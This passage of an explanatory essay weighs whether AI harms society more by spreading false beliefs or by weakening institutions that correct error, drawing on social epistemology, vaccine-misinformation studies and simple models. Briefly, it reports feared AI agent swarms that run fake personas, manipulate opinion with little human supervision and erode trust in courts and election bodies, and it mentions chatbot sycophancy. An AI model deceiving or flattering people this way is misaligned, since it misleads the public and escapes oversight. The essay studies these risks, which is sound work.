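# AI Harm to What People Believe and to the Institutions That Correct Error

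## Beliefs and the institutions that correct them

Artificial intelligence could harm a society's knowledge in two ways. It could lead people to believe false things, through forged videos, machine-written propaganda or chatbots that give wrong answers in a confident tone. It could also weaken the institutions that help people find out they were wrong, such as scientific review, news reporting, courts and official statistics. People who worry about one of these harms usually worry about the other, but the two call for different remedies and leave different evidence, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

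*Belief contents* are what people hold to be true or false, judged claim by claim, such as that a vaccine is dangerous or that a bridge will hold. An *epistemic institution* is an organised practice that tests claims and corrects errors. Examples include peer review (in which researchers vet one another's work before publication), reporting, trials and the compiling of official statistics. In *Knowledge Institutions in Constitutional Democracy*, the legal scholar Vicki Jackson (2022) uses a related term, "knowledge institutions", for lasting bodies whose central purpose is to create or spread knowledge by the standards of a discipline. Jackson (2025), in *The Trump Administration's Attack on Knowledge Institutions*, includes universities, the truth-oriented press and government data offices among them. One reason to define an epistemic institution by its practice rather than by the body that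 carries it out is that a university can keep its buildings and students while its reviewing deteriorates.

*Error correction* means detecting a false claim, publicly rejecting it and replacing it. All three steps are necessary, so a chemist who spots a colleague's mistake but tells nobody has not corrected it.

*Truth-tracking* is the tendency of a person or system to reach the true answer, and to change its answer when the evidence changes. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted to separate knowledge from lucky guessing. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998), Nozick held that a person knows something when it is true, the person believes it, and two further conditions hold: in situations close to the actual one, the person would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Many philosophers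 reject this definition of knowledge because it implies that somebody could know "p and q" without knowing q, but the two conditions still describe well enough what we want from a laboratory or a court.

### Goldman's standard

Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people acquire knowledge from and with one another, needs a way to tell good institutions from bad ones. The most influential proposal, from Alvin Goldman's *Social Epistemology* (1999), is to judge a social practice by how much true belief it produces. Goldman called this approach "veritistic", from the Latin for truth. He rejects the obvious alternative, judging practices by how much agreement they produce, because although agreement keeps the peace, a consensus on something false, such as that the earth is flat, is not an intellectual achievement.

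A rise in somebody's confidence in a claim from 0.40 to 0.80 is a gain in what Goldman calls truth-possession if the claim is true, and a loss if it is false. A community's truth-possession is the average across its members. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, repeats Goldman's example of four people whose confidence in a true claim starts at 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20, a mean of 0.55. After they apply some practice, such as consulting an expert, the figures are 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, a mean of 0.75. This counts as a gain of 0.20 for the practice, even though the third person became less confident in the true claim. The change in the mean is then averaged over many applications of the practice.

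Judging a system is different from judging a person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) gives an example of the latter, in which Sylvia's neighbour tells her that a poodle has fouled her doorstep and the philosopher asks whether Sylvia has good enough reason to believe it. Judging a system involves rates, such as how often a trial procedure reaches the right verdict and whether another procedure would do better. Examining one juror's beliefs in one case cannot answer those questions.

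Forensic laboratories show what the second kind of inquiry can turn up. Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, describes work by the economist Roger Koppl, who traced many false forensic reports to monopoly. Each jurisdiction typically uses a single laboratory, the staff know that prosecutors prefer to hear of a match, and no competitor will contradict them. Koppl and colleagues ran a gaming experiment that imitated this arrangement, and found that three senders of reports in place of one cut the system's error rate by two-thirds. Players in a game are not forensic scientists, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real laboratories. The remedy is still instructive, because it leaves the competence of each analyst alone and changes only how the reports meet. Goldman adds that it might work best if each laboratory stayed ignorant of what the others had reported, so that they could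 not collude. Here an institution becomes more accurate because some of the people in it know less. (The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* mentions formal arguments that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals, and the reverse.)

One objection to scoring a practice by the truth it yields is that we seem to need to know the truth already, and in the interesting cases nobody does. Goldman answered that it is worth stating clearly what we are looking for even when it is hard to tell who meets the standard, much as a firm should write down the qualifications for a job before it interviews anyone. Olsson objected that a list of qualifications no one can ever check wastes the firm's time. Olsson's better answer is that we can often judge a method's reliability without knowing the truth in the case at hand. For example, we can use a meteorologist's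 record to judge how far to trust tomorrow's forecast without knowing tomorrow's weather.

Judging a practice by its record works as long as the record is a fair guide, and Goldman warned that it may not be. A practice may have done well partly by luck. We want to know its propensity, meaning how it would perform over the range of cases it might meet, including those it has not met yet. An institution that has lost its staff or its independence can still be trusted for some time because of its excellent past record.

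### A rumour and a closed laboratory

Two cases with invented numbers illustrate the measure. In a town supplied by one reservoir, 95% of people correctly believe the water is safe. On a Monday, somebody posts a forged notice reporting an industrial solvent in the supply, and by evening 70% of the town believes it. The town's laboratory tests the water and finds no solvent. The local paper prints the results and an account of the forgery, and by the following Monday 93% of people again believe the water is safe. The *correction rate* is the proportion of people holding a false belief who abandon it in a given period, which here is 90% in a week.

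In the second case, the council closes the laboratory to save money, and no rumour spreads. The water is still safe and 95% of people still believe it is, so a poll would give the same result before and after the closure. But their belief no longer depends on whether the water is safe, so if solvent seeped into the reservoir, the same 95% would go on drinking the water.

Two measures from *Group knowledge and group rationality* (List, 2005), a paper about committees and expert panels, show the difference. Positive reliability is the probability of believing a claim when it is true, and negative reliability is the probability of not believing it when it is false. For the claim "the water is safe", closing the laboratory leaves the town's positive reliability at 95%, but its negative reliability might fall from 90% to 5% because the laboratory is no longer there to raise the alarm.

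Olsson suggests scoring such lopsided practices by their expected value, which is the average of the score if the claim is true and the score if it is false, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose the water is unsafe 1% of the time, and that everyone either believes the claim or rejects it. The town then scores 0.9495 with the laboratory (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.90) and 0.941 without it (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05). The difference is less than one percentage point, compared with a loss of 65 points at the height of the rumour.

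The rumour lasted a week, though, and the closure goes on. If we treat the whole week as being as bad as the Monday evening, the rumour caused about four and a half days of error per resident. The closure causes about three days per resident each year, so it overtakes the rumour after about eighteen months. If the water were unsafe 10% of the time, the closure would overtake the rumour within two months; if it were unsafe one day in a thousand, that would take nearly fifteen years. Under Goldman's standard, then, which damage is worse depends on how often new errors arise and how long they last when nobody is looking for them.

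The arithmetic also leaves out what people do during the days of error it counts. A week of panic might send families to a private well that really is polluted, or a crowd to the gates of a chemical works, and a correction the following Monday would come too late for anyone hurt. Goldman concedes that other kinds of value can outweigh intellectual value, and they do when lives are at stake.

The two cases are connected. The rumour died in a week because the town had a laboratory. If the same forgery were posted a year after the laboratory closed, no test results would contradict it, and it might last for months. Conversely, if enough people come to believe that the laboratory fakes its results, the council may close it with the voters' support.

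### Epistemic security

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) largely introduced the distinction between beliefs and the processes behind them into the discussion of AI. It grew out of a collaboration between the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and the British defence ministry's research laboratory. It appeared in October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus made a common public response harder to organise, as CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* recounts.

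Seger and colleagues call a society epistemically secure when it reliably averts threats to the processes by which its members produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. A society full of mistaken people could meet this definition as long as those processes kept working. The town with the closed laboratory would fail it, even though nearly everyone there believed the truth.

Seger and colleagues ran a series of workshops on imagined crises to see where well-informed decision-making would break down, and drew out four themes. Hostile or careless actors can interfere with decisions more easily than before. Abundant information spreads attention thin, so people may miss what they urgently need to know. Closed communities that reject unwelcome information form quickly and persist. And the technologies that produce and pass on information make it harder to tell which sources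 deserve trust. AI bears most directly on this last theme, because a language model can imitate the style of any source and a recommendation algorithm removes much of the context readers used to judge sources. Among other recommendations, the researchers called for methods to monitor changes in a society's epistemic systems. They also warned against treating the threats separately, each with its own fix, because fixing one weakness may open another.

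Later work focused more on AI. CSER describes Elizabeth Seger's subsequent research, on "epistemic threats" from AI and whether they contribute to risks to human survival, as an extension of the 2020 project. In an interview published by Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, the media scholar John Wihbey discussed the dangers to journalism, social media moderation and opinion polling in turn. Wihbey was particularly worried about a feedback loop in which AI shapes what people believe, they talk and act accordingly, and their words become material for the next model.

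The phrase "epistemic security" is still used broadly. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, uses it for a society's collective ability to produce and exchange trustworthy information. *Epistemic security*, from GFMD, an international network of media-support organisations, distinguishes "information integrity", the quality of content, from "epistemic security", the stability of the system that produces knowledge. Seger pointed out in International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* that even a sound system needs an audience that responds to it. These definitions do not identify where the worst danger lies.

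There are three main views about which danger from AI is the most serious. Some hold that it is false beliefs, because people act on what they believe and AI makes persuasive falsehoods easy to produce. Others hold that it is the failure of correction, because every society holds errors and is protected by its means of finding them. This view is close to that of Jonathan Rauch's book *The Constitution of Knowledge*, and *Constituting Knowledge in Academia* (Whittington, 2021) singles out the book's emphasis on institutions. Still others fear that people who have learned that anything can be faked will stop believing true reports along with false ones. This is usually called *generalized distrust*, and it is the opposite failing to *credulity*, the acceptance of too many false claims. Credulous and distrustful publics both lack *discernment*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

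The dispute between them involves two questions. The first is which kind of damage could grow into a catastrophe rather than a lasting harm that societies learn to live with. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, thinks the danger lies partly in how much epistemic security modern crises require. The second is how anyone would notice the damage in time. Pollsters can ask people whether they believe a rumour, but noticing damage to an institution requires a *leading indicator*, a measurement that worsens before the failure it warns of. In the town with the reservoir, that would have been something like the number of water samples taken each month.

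## The case that false beliefs are the main danger

The first of the three views starts from the fact that people act on their beliefs, often before anyone has checked them. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* describes an example from Samoa. In July 2018 two children died there after measles vaccinations because nurses had mistakenly mixed the vaccine with curare, a paralysing drug, instead of water. Local campaigners used Facebook to urge parents to refuse the vaccine, and coverage fell to 31%. Measles broke out in September 2019, causing more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a country of 200,000 people. The authorities then vaccinated 95% of those eligible, and the outbreak ended.

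It is hard to say how much of the fall the campaigners caused, since two deaths would have frightened parents even without Facebook. But children went unprotected because of a false belief that the vaccine itself was dangerous, and the official campaign began after the disease had arrived.

People who hold this view mostly write about *misinformation*, meaning false or misleading information, and *disinformation*, which someone spreads to deceive. In *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*, Lewandowsky, van der Linden and Norman (2024) call disinformation "the coin of the modern realm" and list the denial of vaccines, climate change, election results and war crimes among its results. Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, went further in a debate that Undark published as *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), arguing that misinformation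 starts some wars, worsens others and makes climate change harder to deal with, so that it "affects all other risks and it's also a risk in itself".

The institutions that societies use to correct false beliefs, such as health ministries and courts, themselves depend on what people believe. Voters and politicians decide whether to fund a statistics office, its staff decide what to publish, and the public decides whether to take notice. If enough of them come to believe something false about the office, it will lose its funding or its audience.

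Elections show the dependence most clearly, because the losing side has to believe that the count was fair and that it could win next time. Even an accurate count is not much use if a large part of the country believes it was rigged. *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making* describes these beliefs as common knowledge that a democracy needs to coordinate at all, and cites the attempt to overturn the 2020 American election as a sign of what happens without it.

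False beliefs can also turn people against those who correct errors. In *Misinformation and the epistemic integrity of democracy*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues reviewed disinformation campaigns and found that they follow a common pattern in discrediting science and scientists. The latest targets are researchers who study misinformation. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Jennifer Allen and David Rand blame conservative accusations of censorship for the effective shutdown of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied abuse of online platforms.

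However, the people who start an attack on an institution may believe nothing false about it, and this part of the argument doesn't account for them. In *Liars know they are lying*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2024) want to separate disinformation from honest disagreement. The liars in their title have accurate beliefs and a motive, and they spread false beliefs to recruit everyone else. A politician with a secure majority might close a laboratory without recruiting anybody.

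### The exchange in *Nature*

In June 2024, *Nature* published two articles on the same day that seemed to contradict each other. In the first, Ceren Budak, Duncan Watts and three colleagues reviewed the behavioural research and rejected three common impressions: that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms drive this exposure, and that social media are the main cause of many wider social problems. One of those colleagues, the Microsoft economist David Rothschild, explained their reasons in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024).

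Rothschild's first reason was scale. Russian propaganda in 2016 made up a tiny share of the news people saw on Facebook, and Facebook supplied only a small part of the news they saw overall. An occasional false item should have little effect, because people's picture of the world comes from seeing a story repeatedly. Rothschild also said that algorithms tend to pull users towards the centre, and that harmful material mainly reaches people who want it. Finally, Rothschild argued that unrest organised on Facebook is not necessarily caused by it, since French protesters used the site but people in France had been rioting for a couple of centuries before it existed.

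In the second article, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, including van der Linden, argued that false information threatens democracy more than readers might think, because it can increase polarisation and undermine trust in elections. They made a longer case that December in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024), arguing that misinformation is common enough to matter on any reasonably inclusive definition and has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour.

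Much of the disagreement is about what to count as misinformation. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, point out that Budak's group measured false claims from unreliable clickbait sites, which reach few people, and that the effects are much larger if the definition includes hyperpartisan material from mainstream outlets. Rothschild thought that the two sides were talking past each other and that neither was trivialising the harm. He said the practical question was whether to focus on the typical user or on the extreme groups where the harm is concentrated.

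The harm is concentrated in small groups, but that is not very reassuring to anyone worried about catastrophe. Van der Linden argues that when a few percentage points decide an election, a propagandist needs to sway only a vulnerable subgroup. The crowd that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 was a tiny fraction of the electorate. The two sides disagree about whether such people would have acted the same way without the false beliefs. Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, maintain that researchers have not established that beliefs of this kind cause aberrant behaviour.

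### Views multiplied by effect

Watts, who co-wrote the sceptical article, also worked with Allen and Rand on the most careful attempt so far to quantify the damage, published in *Science* in May 2024. They reasoned that a story can change behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and it persuades them. They therefore treated impact as exposure multiplied by persuasive effect, and estimated the two separately for COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook.

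VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes an experiment in which 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and after how willing they were to be vaccinated. A single false item lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, another 10,122 people saw headlines from 90 widely shared vaccine articles, and a separate group rated each headline for qualities such as surprise, plausibility and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted a drop in willingness was how strongly the headline suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. False headlines lowered willingness more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for suggested harm. Whether the story came from a mainstream or a disreputable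 outlet also made no significant difference.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains how the researchers extended their results to stories they had not tested. They combined crowd ratings with language-processing software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 widely shared vaccine links from the first three months of 2021, then weighted each prediction by Facebook's count of views.

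CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports 8.7 million views of links that fact-checkers had flagged, among about 233 million American users, or 0.037 views per user. At a loss of 1.5 points per view, that comes to about 0.056 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05. The estimate for vaccine-sceptical stories that nobody had flagged is 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

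These stories each did less damage per view than a flagged falsehood, but people saw them far more often. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that federal health officials were investigating the cause. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The headline contained nothing false, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never click on it.

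The researchers estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen this material. A 2.3-point drop in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so the estimate implies that somewhat more than half of them would otherwise have been vaccinated. The figure is exploratory because the experiments recorded only what people said they would do straight after reading one headline, and multiplying that effect by the number of views assumes that the tenth such headline affects a reader as much as the first. But the data covered only links, not videos, photographs or plain text posts, so the true total could be higher.

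The figure for flagged falsehoods is small partly because Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people. The 46-fold gap therefore compares stories that had received some correction with stories that had received none, and it does not show how far the falsehoods would have spread if nobody had been checking.

The study does rule out defining the harm by whether the content is false. If misinformation means fabricated news from disreputable sites, then hardly any of the estimated damage came from it. Allen and Rand consider instead counting anything that leaves people misinformed, which would include respectable newspapers and politicians' televised remarks. This definition suits the view that false beliefs are the main danger, since that view concerns what people end up believing. But it makes the harm much harder to police, because fact-checkers can show that a claim is false more easily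 than that a true one misleads. Allen and Rand suggest testing in experiments how a story changes the relevant beliefs.

Even then, the measure would still depend on institutions. The *Science* study counted every drop in willingness to be vaccinated as damage. If the vaccine had been dangerous, the study would have counted an accurate warning as damage, just as it did the *Tribune* headline. We can call the result harm only because clinical trials and safety monitoring had already shown that the vaccine was worth taking.

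### What AI is said to add

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of what AI changes with Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who include both Rand and van der Linden, attribute this failure partly to the cost and slowness of human staff. They fear "swarms" of AI agents that maintain persistent false identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to responses, with little human supervision.

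Such a swarm could increase both the number of people who see a message and the effect of each view. One operator could run thousands of personas around the clock, and they could like one another's posts so that ranking algorithms show those posts to more people. The agents could also fit a message to a community's slang and grievances, test huge numbers of variants and keep the ones that work. When many people seem to have reached the same opinion independently, others tend to move towards it, whatever the evidence. Language models can also respond to objections, and in laboratory settings they have shifted deeply held beliefs.

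But text that is easy to produce does not always find readers. The *Tribune* headline did its damage because a trusted newspaper already had an audience, and a thousandfold increase in propaganda could go largely unread. Chatbots may be the more serious source of false beliefs because their users come to them with questions. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) put persuasion and manipulation first among three mechanisms by which AI could cause a general decline in how societies form beliefs. They include unintended harm, such as harm from sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user. They also think AI could improve people's reasoning as no earlier tool has, though not by default.

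The Facebook result suggests that AI could also be used to search the day's accurate reporting for whatever would mislead a given audience and pass it on. Fact-checkers looking for falsehoods would find nothing to flag. This is an extrapolation, since human editors wrote the 2021 headlines.

Schroeder and colleagues extend the argument to institutions. A swarm could spread small, growing doubts about electoral commissions, courts or statistics bureaus until the public would tolerate a postponed election. It could also fill the web with fabricated chatter that ends up in the training data of later models, which would damage tools that people might otherwise use to check a claim. They present these outcomes as conditional, and in October 2026 *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Mali and Ethiopia, still described the full capabilities of such swarms as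 emerging.

### Did correction fail first?

Several of these cases also look like failures of correction. In Samoa, nobody managed to regain parents' trust in the fourteen months between the children's deaths and the outbreak. On Facebook, the falsehoods that fact-checkers caught reached few people, while the headline they let pass reached tens of millions. Every society constantly produces errors. If the ones that do great damage are those that nobody corrected, then the false belief is a symptom of an earlier failure by the people and institutions that should have corrected it.

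Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris who debated van der Linden for Undark, also thinks false beliefs are mostly a symptom, but of people's demand for them. For example, injecting a healthy baby with something derived from a disease is deeply counterintuitive, so some parents will always recoil from it and look for stories to justify the feeling. Advertising, political campaigns and religious missions have very small effects on what people think, and Mercier sees no reason why misinformation would be different.

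Defenders of the view answer that a correction comes too late for people who have already died. This is a good answer for measles, and perhaps a better one for a fabrication released during a crisis. It shows that false beliefs can be deadly, but not that they are the main danger.

Van der Linden replied to Mercier by asking where the demand for false claims comes from. He argued that people who storm the Capitol, or who think a certain minority controls the media, built their convictions from what they had seen and heard. The two disagreed over the effect of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which falsely linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Mercier said that American vaccination rates held steady even when the press later covered the paper heavily. Van der Linden said that British rates had dropped sharply, and the programme's fact-check confirmed a fall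 in Britain. The case supports van der Linden against Mercier, but it is awkward for the wider view, because the false belief came from a leading medical journal, which took years to retract the paper.

The most substantial reply is that correction often fails because of what people already believe. A health ministry cannot reassure parents who think it is lying to them, and a fact-checker cannot help readers who think fact-checking is censorship. That would explain why competent institutions sometimes achieve so little. It does not settle whether the false beliefs or the institutional failures came first, since parents may distrust a ministry because its nurses killed two children. Schroeder and colleagues accept that causality runs both ways, and that the quality of a country's governance affects how much harm a swarm can do there. At the end of the debate, Van der Linden hoped to find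 out how much of people's prior belief comes from earlier false information and how much was there all along, but did not expect this to be easy to measure.

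## The case that failing error correction is the main danger

The second view holds that people will always have many false beliefs, whatever their source, and that a society can live with them as long as somebody can find and correct the errors. On this view, AI is most dangerous where it could prevent that correction.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the argument its classic form in a 1960 lecture, *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*. He proposed asking how we can hope to detect and eliminate error, instead of the older question of which sources of knowledge are the most reliable, which philosophers had answered with the senses or the intellect. He thought the older question was as misguided as asking who should rule. Since no ruler is ideal, it is better to ask how to organise political institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, and he thought the same reasoning applied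 to sources of knowledge. His method for finding error was criticism. People should criticise their own theories if they can, but a society can manage without that, because others may do it for them.

If criticism can come from other people, it matters a great deal whether they have somewhere to make it. Critical Rationalism's *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) collects passages on this point from Popper's earlier books. Popper held that science is objective because scientists' work is public and rivals can attack it, not because scientists are impartial. To find out what scientific progress depends on, he imagined trying to stop it. He listed laboratories, journals, conferences, universities and eventually the printing press as things one would have to close or control, which can be done without persuading anyone of a falsehood.

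In *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (Nautilus, 2013), the physicist David Deutsch thinks a patient should ask whether a treatment has survived serious attempts to find something wrong with it, rather than whether the doctor or the patient is more likely to be right about it. Few patients can run a clinical trial, so in practice they have to rely on somebody else having run one. This is why the argument ends up being about institutions even when it starts with individuals.

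The journalist Jonathan Rauch used this philosophy to describe how modern institutions work, first in the essay "The Constitution of Knowledge" (Rauch, 2018) and then in a 2021 book of the same name. He pictures a funnel. Millions of people put ideas in at the wide end, and nobody may stop them. Researchers, editors, lawyers and others then look for mistakes, and the few claims that survive come out at the narrow end, into textbooks and expert testimony. The people involved do not have to agree on the facts, but a critical mass must agree on how to test a claim and who does the testing. Rauch took CNN's firing of three senior journalists in 2017 for getting a story wrong as proof that the network had standards, while Donald Trump celebrated it as proof that the network was dishonest.

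But Rauch's condition is itself about beliefs, so the second view has to treat some beliefs as important. It has to rank one small group, beliefs about how to settle disagreements, above beliefs about vaccines or election results.

### How a correction happens

For an institution to correct an error, someone has to detect it, have a reason to report it, and be listened to, and then the record has to change.

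Detecting an error requires access to the evidence. The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis complained in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that in most fields the data and methods behind published papers were unavailable or soon disappeared, so readers who suspected a mistake could not check. Detection also requires people who understand the subject, and Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries that AI will leave fewer of them. If a chatbot's answers are mostly right, its users have less reason to learn why, and they become worse at noticing when it is wrong. Hila's argument is philosophical, and the paper does not measure this effect. Finally, the checkers must not share the error. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that apparently separate AI agents may share an underlying model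 and training data, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right.

People who detect an error may have good reasons to keep quiet. Soviet biologists knew enough to see that the agronomist Trofim Lysenko was wrong to reject genetics, but Lysenko kept Stalin's support, and the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who opposed him, died in prison. Wink (2025), in notes on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus*, contrasts this with giving Nobel prizes to scientists who overturn convention. Milder discouragement also keeps people quiet. Ioannidis observed that psychologists who refuted a published claim could expect trouble and no credit, and Törnberg notes that universities reward researchers more for writing papers than for reviewing them.

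Some people also stop trusting what they have seen. In *Defending the Constitution of Knowledge*, an interview with Benjamin Klutsey, Rauch recalls a 1951 experiment in which seven people working for the experimenter gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The eighth person, the real subject, went along with them about a third of the time. Some subjects said afterwards that they had known the answer was wrong, while others had wondered whether the group was seeing something they had missed.

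Getting a hearing is difficult because nobody can listen to everyone. Rauch defends ignoring most claims, such as that the CIA is controlling somebody through their dental fillings, because checking takes time and money. But the same habit can shut out an outsider who is right. A reviewer of Rauch's book objected in *Critical Inquiry* that power regulates who takes part in the discussion. People usually use credentials to decide whom to listen to, but credentials can be abused. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) argue in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* that dishonest speakers exploit the commitments that normally make a certified claim trustworthy.

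Even a critic who wins the argument may not get the record changed. *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract Wakefield's vaccine paper. Papers that relied on a retracted one usually stay unchanged, and Törnberg suggests linking each correction to the later work that depends on the disputed finding. Elections can also fail at the correction stage. In the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari says that dictators rarely abolish elections and instead keep holding them and winning every time.

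A failure at any of these steps stops a correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the previous one has. Then about 66% of errors get corrected. If the success rate of one step falls to 10% and the others stay the same, only about 7% do. A scientific field could have open data, brave critics and fair-minded editors, and still correct almost nothing because nobody updates the literature.

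### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that each year a share *m* of the people who do not hold a false belief adopt it, and a share *c* of those who hold it drop it. The correction rate is *c*. The share of the population holding the belief, *F*, changes at the rate *m*(1 − *F*) − *cF*. It stops changing when as many people adopt the belief as drop it, which happens when *F* = *m*/(*m* + *c*).

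With *m* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.18, the long-run share of believers is 10%. Each year 2% of non-believers take up the belief and 18% of believers give it up, and at that share each group is 1.8% of the population.

Suppose a scare pushes the share from 10% to 40%. The gap above 10% closes at a rate of *m* + *c*. If we treat the changes as continuous, half of it disappears in ln 2/(*m* + *c*) years, which is about 3.5 years here. The share would fall to 25% by then and to 17.5% after seven years.

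AI could make things worse by raising *m* or by lowering *c*:

| Case | *m* | *c* | Long-run share | Half-life of a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.18 | 10% | 3.5 years |
| Falsehoods spread twice as fast | 0.04 | 0.18 | 18% | 3.2 years |
| Correction works half as fast | 0.02 | 0.09 | 18% | 6.3 years |
| Both rates halve | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 6.9 years |

Doubling *m* leads to the same long-run share of believers as halving *c*, because that share depends only on the ratio of *m* to *c*. A pollster who counted believers would get 18% in both societies and could not tell which kind of damage had occurred. But the two societies would recover from a scare at different speeds. Five years after a scare that added 30 percentage points, about 10 of those points would remain in the society with more falsehood, and about 17 in the society with weaker correction.

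The last row is one way of putting Hila's worry into numbers. Suppose chatbots' answers are usually right, which halves the rate at which people pick up a false belief, but people also lose the habit of checking, which halves the correction rate. A poll would show no change, yet the society would take twice as long to recover from a shock.

Weaker correction would also take longer to show up in polls. One year after *c* halves, the share of believers would have risen from 10% to 10.9%, compared with 11.6% one year after *m* doubles. Many ordinary opinion polls could not reliably detect either change.

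None of this proves that correction matters more, because the two rates have symmetrical effects on the long-run share in the model. Someone could reply that we should reduce *m* instead. The case for putting *c* first rests on two further claims. The first is Popper's, that people will never stop making mistakes. If *c* is zero, the whole population eventually holds the false belief, however slowly it spreads. The second is that a single institution corrects errors on many subjects. A propaganda campaign usually raises *m* for a handful of beliefs, whereas the decline of a newspaper or a statistics office lowers *c* for everything it would have checked, including errors that nobody has made yet.

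The second claim seems right for past propaganda but is less certain for AI, which could produce falsehoods on every subject at once. The model also leaves out feedback, such as when a false belief leads voters to cut the budget of the people who would have corrected it.

### Does science correct itself?

The argument assumes that we have a working practice of error correction that we could lose. Science is supposed to be the best example, but Ioannidis doubted that much of its error correction was working.

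His main evidence came from psychology. He started from an estimate by other researchers that a typical study had a 35% chance of detecting a real effect, and that perhaps 10% of the effects psychologists looked for were real. Out of 1,000 such studies, 100 would test for a real effect, and 35 of those would detect it. The other 900 would test for an effect that doesn't exist, but at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 45 of them would appear to find one by chance. Of the 80 positive results, 45, or 56%, would be false.

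False results would do less harm if other scientists repeated the experiments. But a search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900 found that only about 1% of papers reported replications. Fewer than a fifth of those included a direct repeat of the original experiment, and more than half involved at least one of the original authors. Ioannidis assumed a generous replication rate of 4% and still estimated that 53 of every 100 claimed discoveries were false and unchallenged. Replications had repeated the error in another two and corrected it in at most one.

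These figures depend heavily on the guess that 10% of the effects were real. If half were, the same arithmetic would make 12.5% of positive results false. Ioannidis gave a range of 30% to 95% for unchallenged false findings, depending on the field and its researchers' bias. His earlier work also met resistance. Reason (2016) quotes Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, insisting in 2005 that the system was not broken. In 2012 the drug company Amgen reported that it had successfully replicated six of the 53 landmark preclinical studies it had tried to replicate.

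The studies Amgen failed to replicate were landmark studies, which other people build on. This counts against the argument that most unreplicated findings are harmless because nobody uses them, and that scientists check the ones that matter. The correction was also incomplete, because Amgen's report did not name the studies in which it had detected errors, so other laboratories could not tell which ones to avoid.

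A more common reply is that science must be working because aeroplanes fly and computers get faster. Ioannidis thought this argument was very weak, and suggested that Egyptian priests could have said the same about fire and wheels. The number of correct results can rise every year while the number of wrong ones rises faster.

This rules out the optimistic version of the second view, in which science corrects itself by default and we only need to keep AI from interfering. It also raises doubt about how bad a failure of correction really is. Psychology published hardly any replications for a century, and nothing happened that anyone would call a catastrophe. If a field can correct so little and carry on, perhaps societies learn to live with this kind of harm.

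Ioannidis would probably say that people inside a failing system are badly placed to judge it. He imagined a planet where researchers chase spectacular results, nobody replicates anything, and citizens hear daily about new discoveries although nobody has made a serious one for years. Phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull, must have felt secure too. But his own article is evidence that things were not so bad on Earth. It appeared in a psychology journal, in an issue full of psychologists documenting what was wrong with their field, which was a form of correction, though a very late one.

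### Beliefs that survive correction

A correction can also reach people and fail to change what they think. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when asked to explain features of the fire. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

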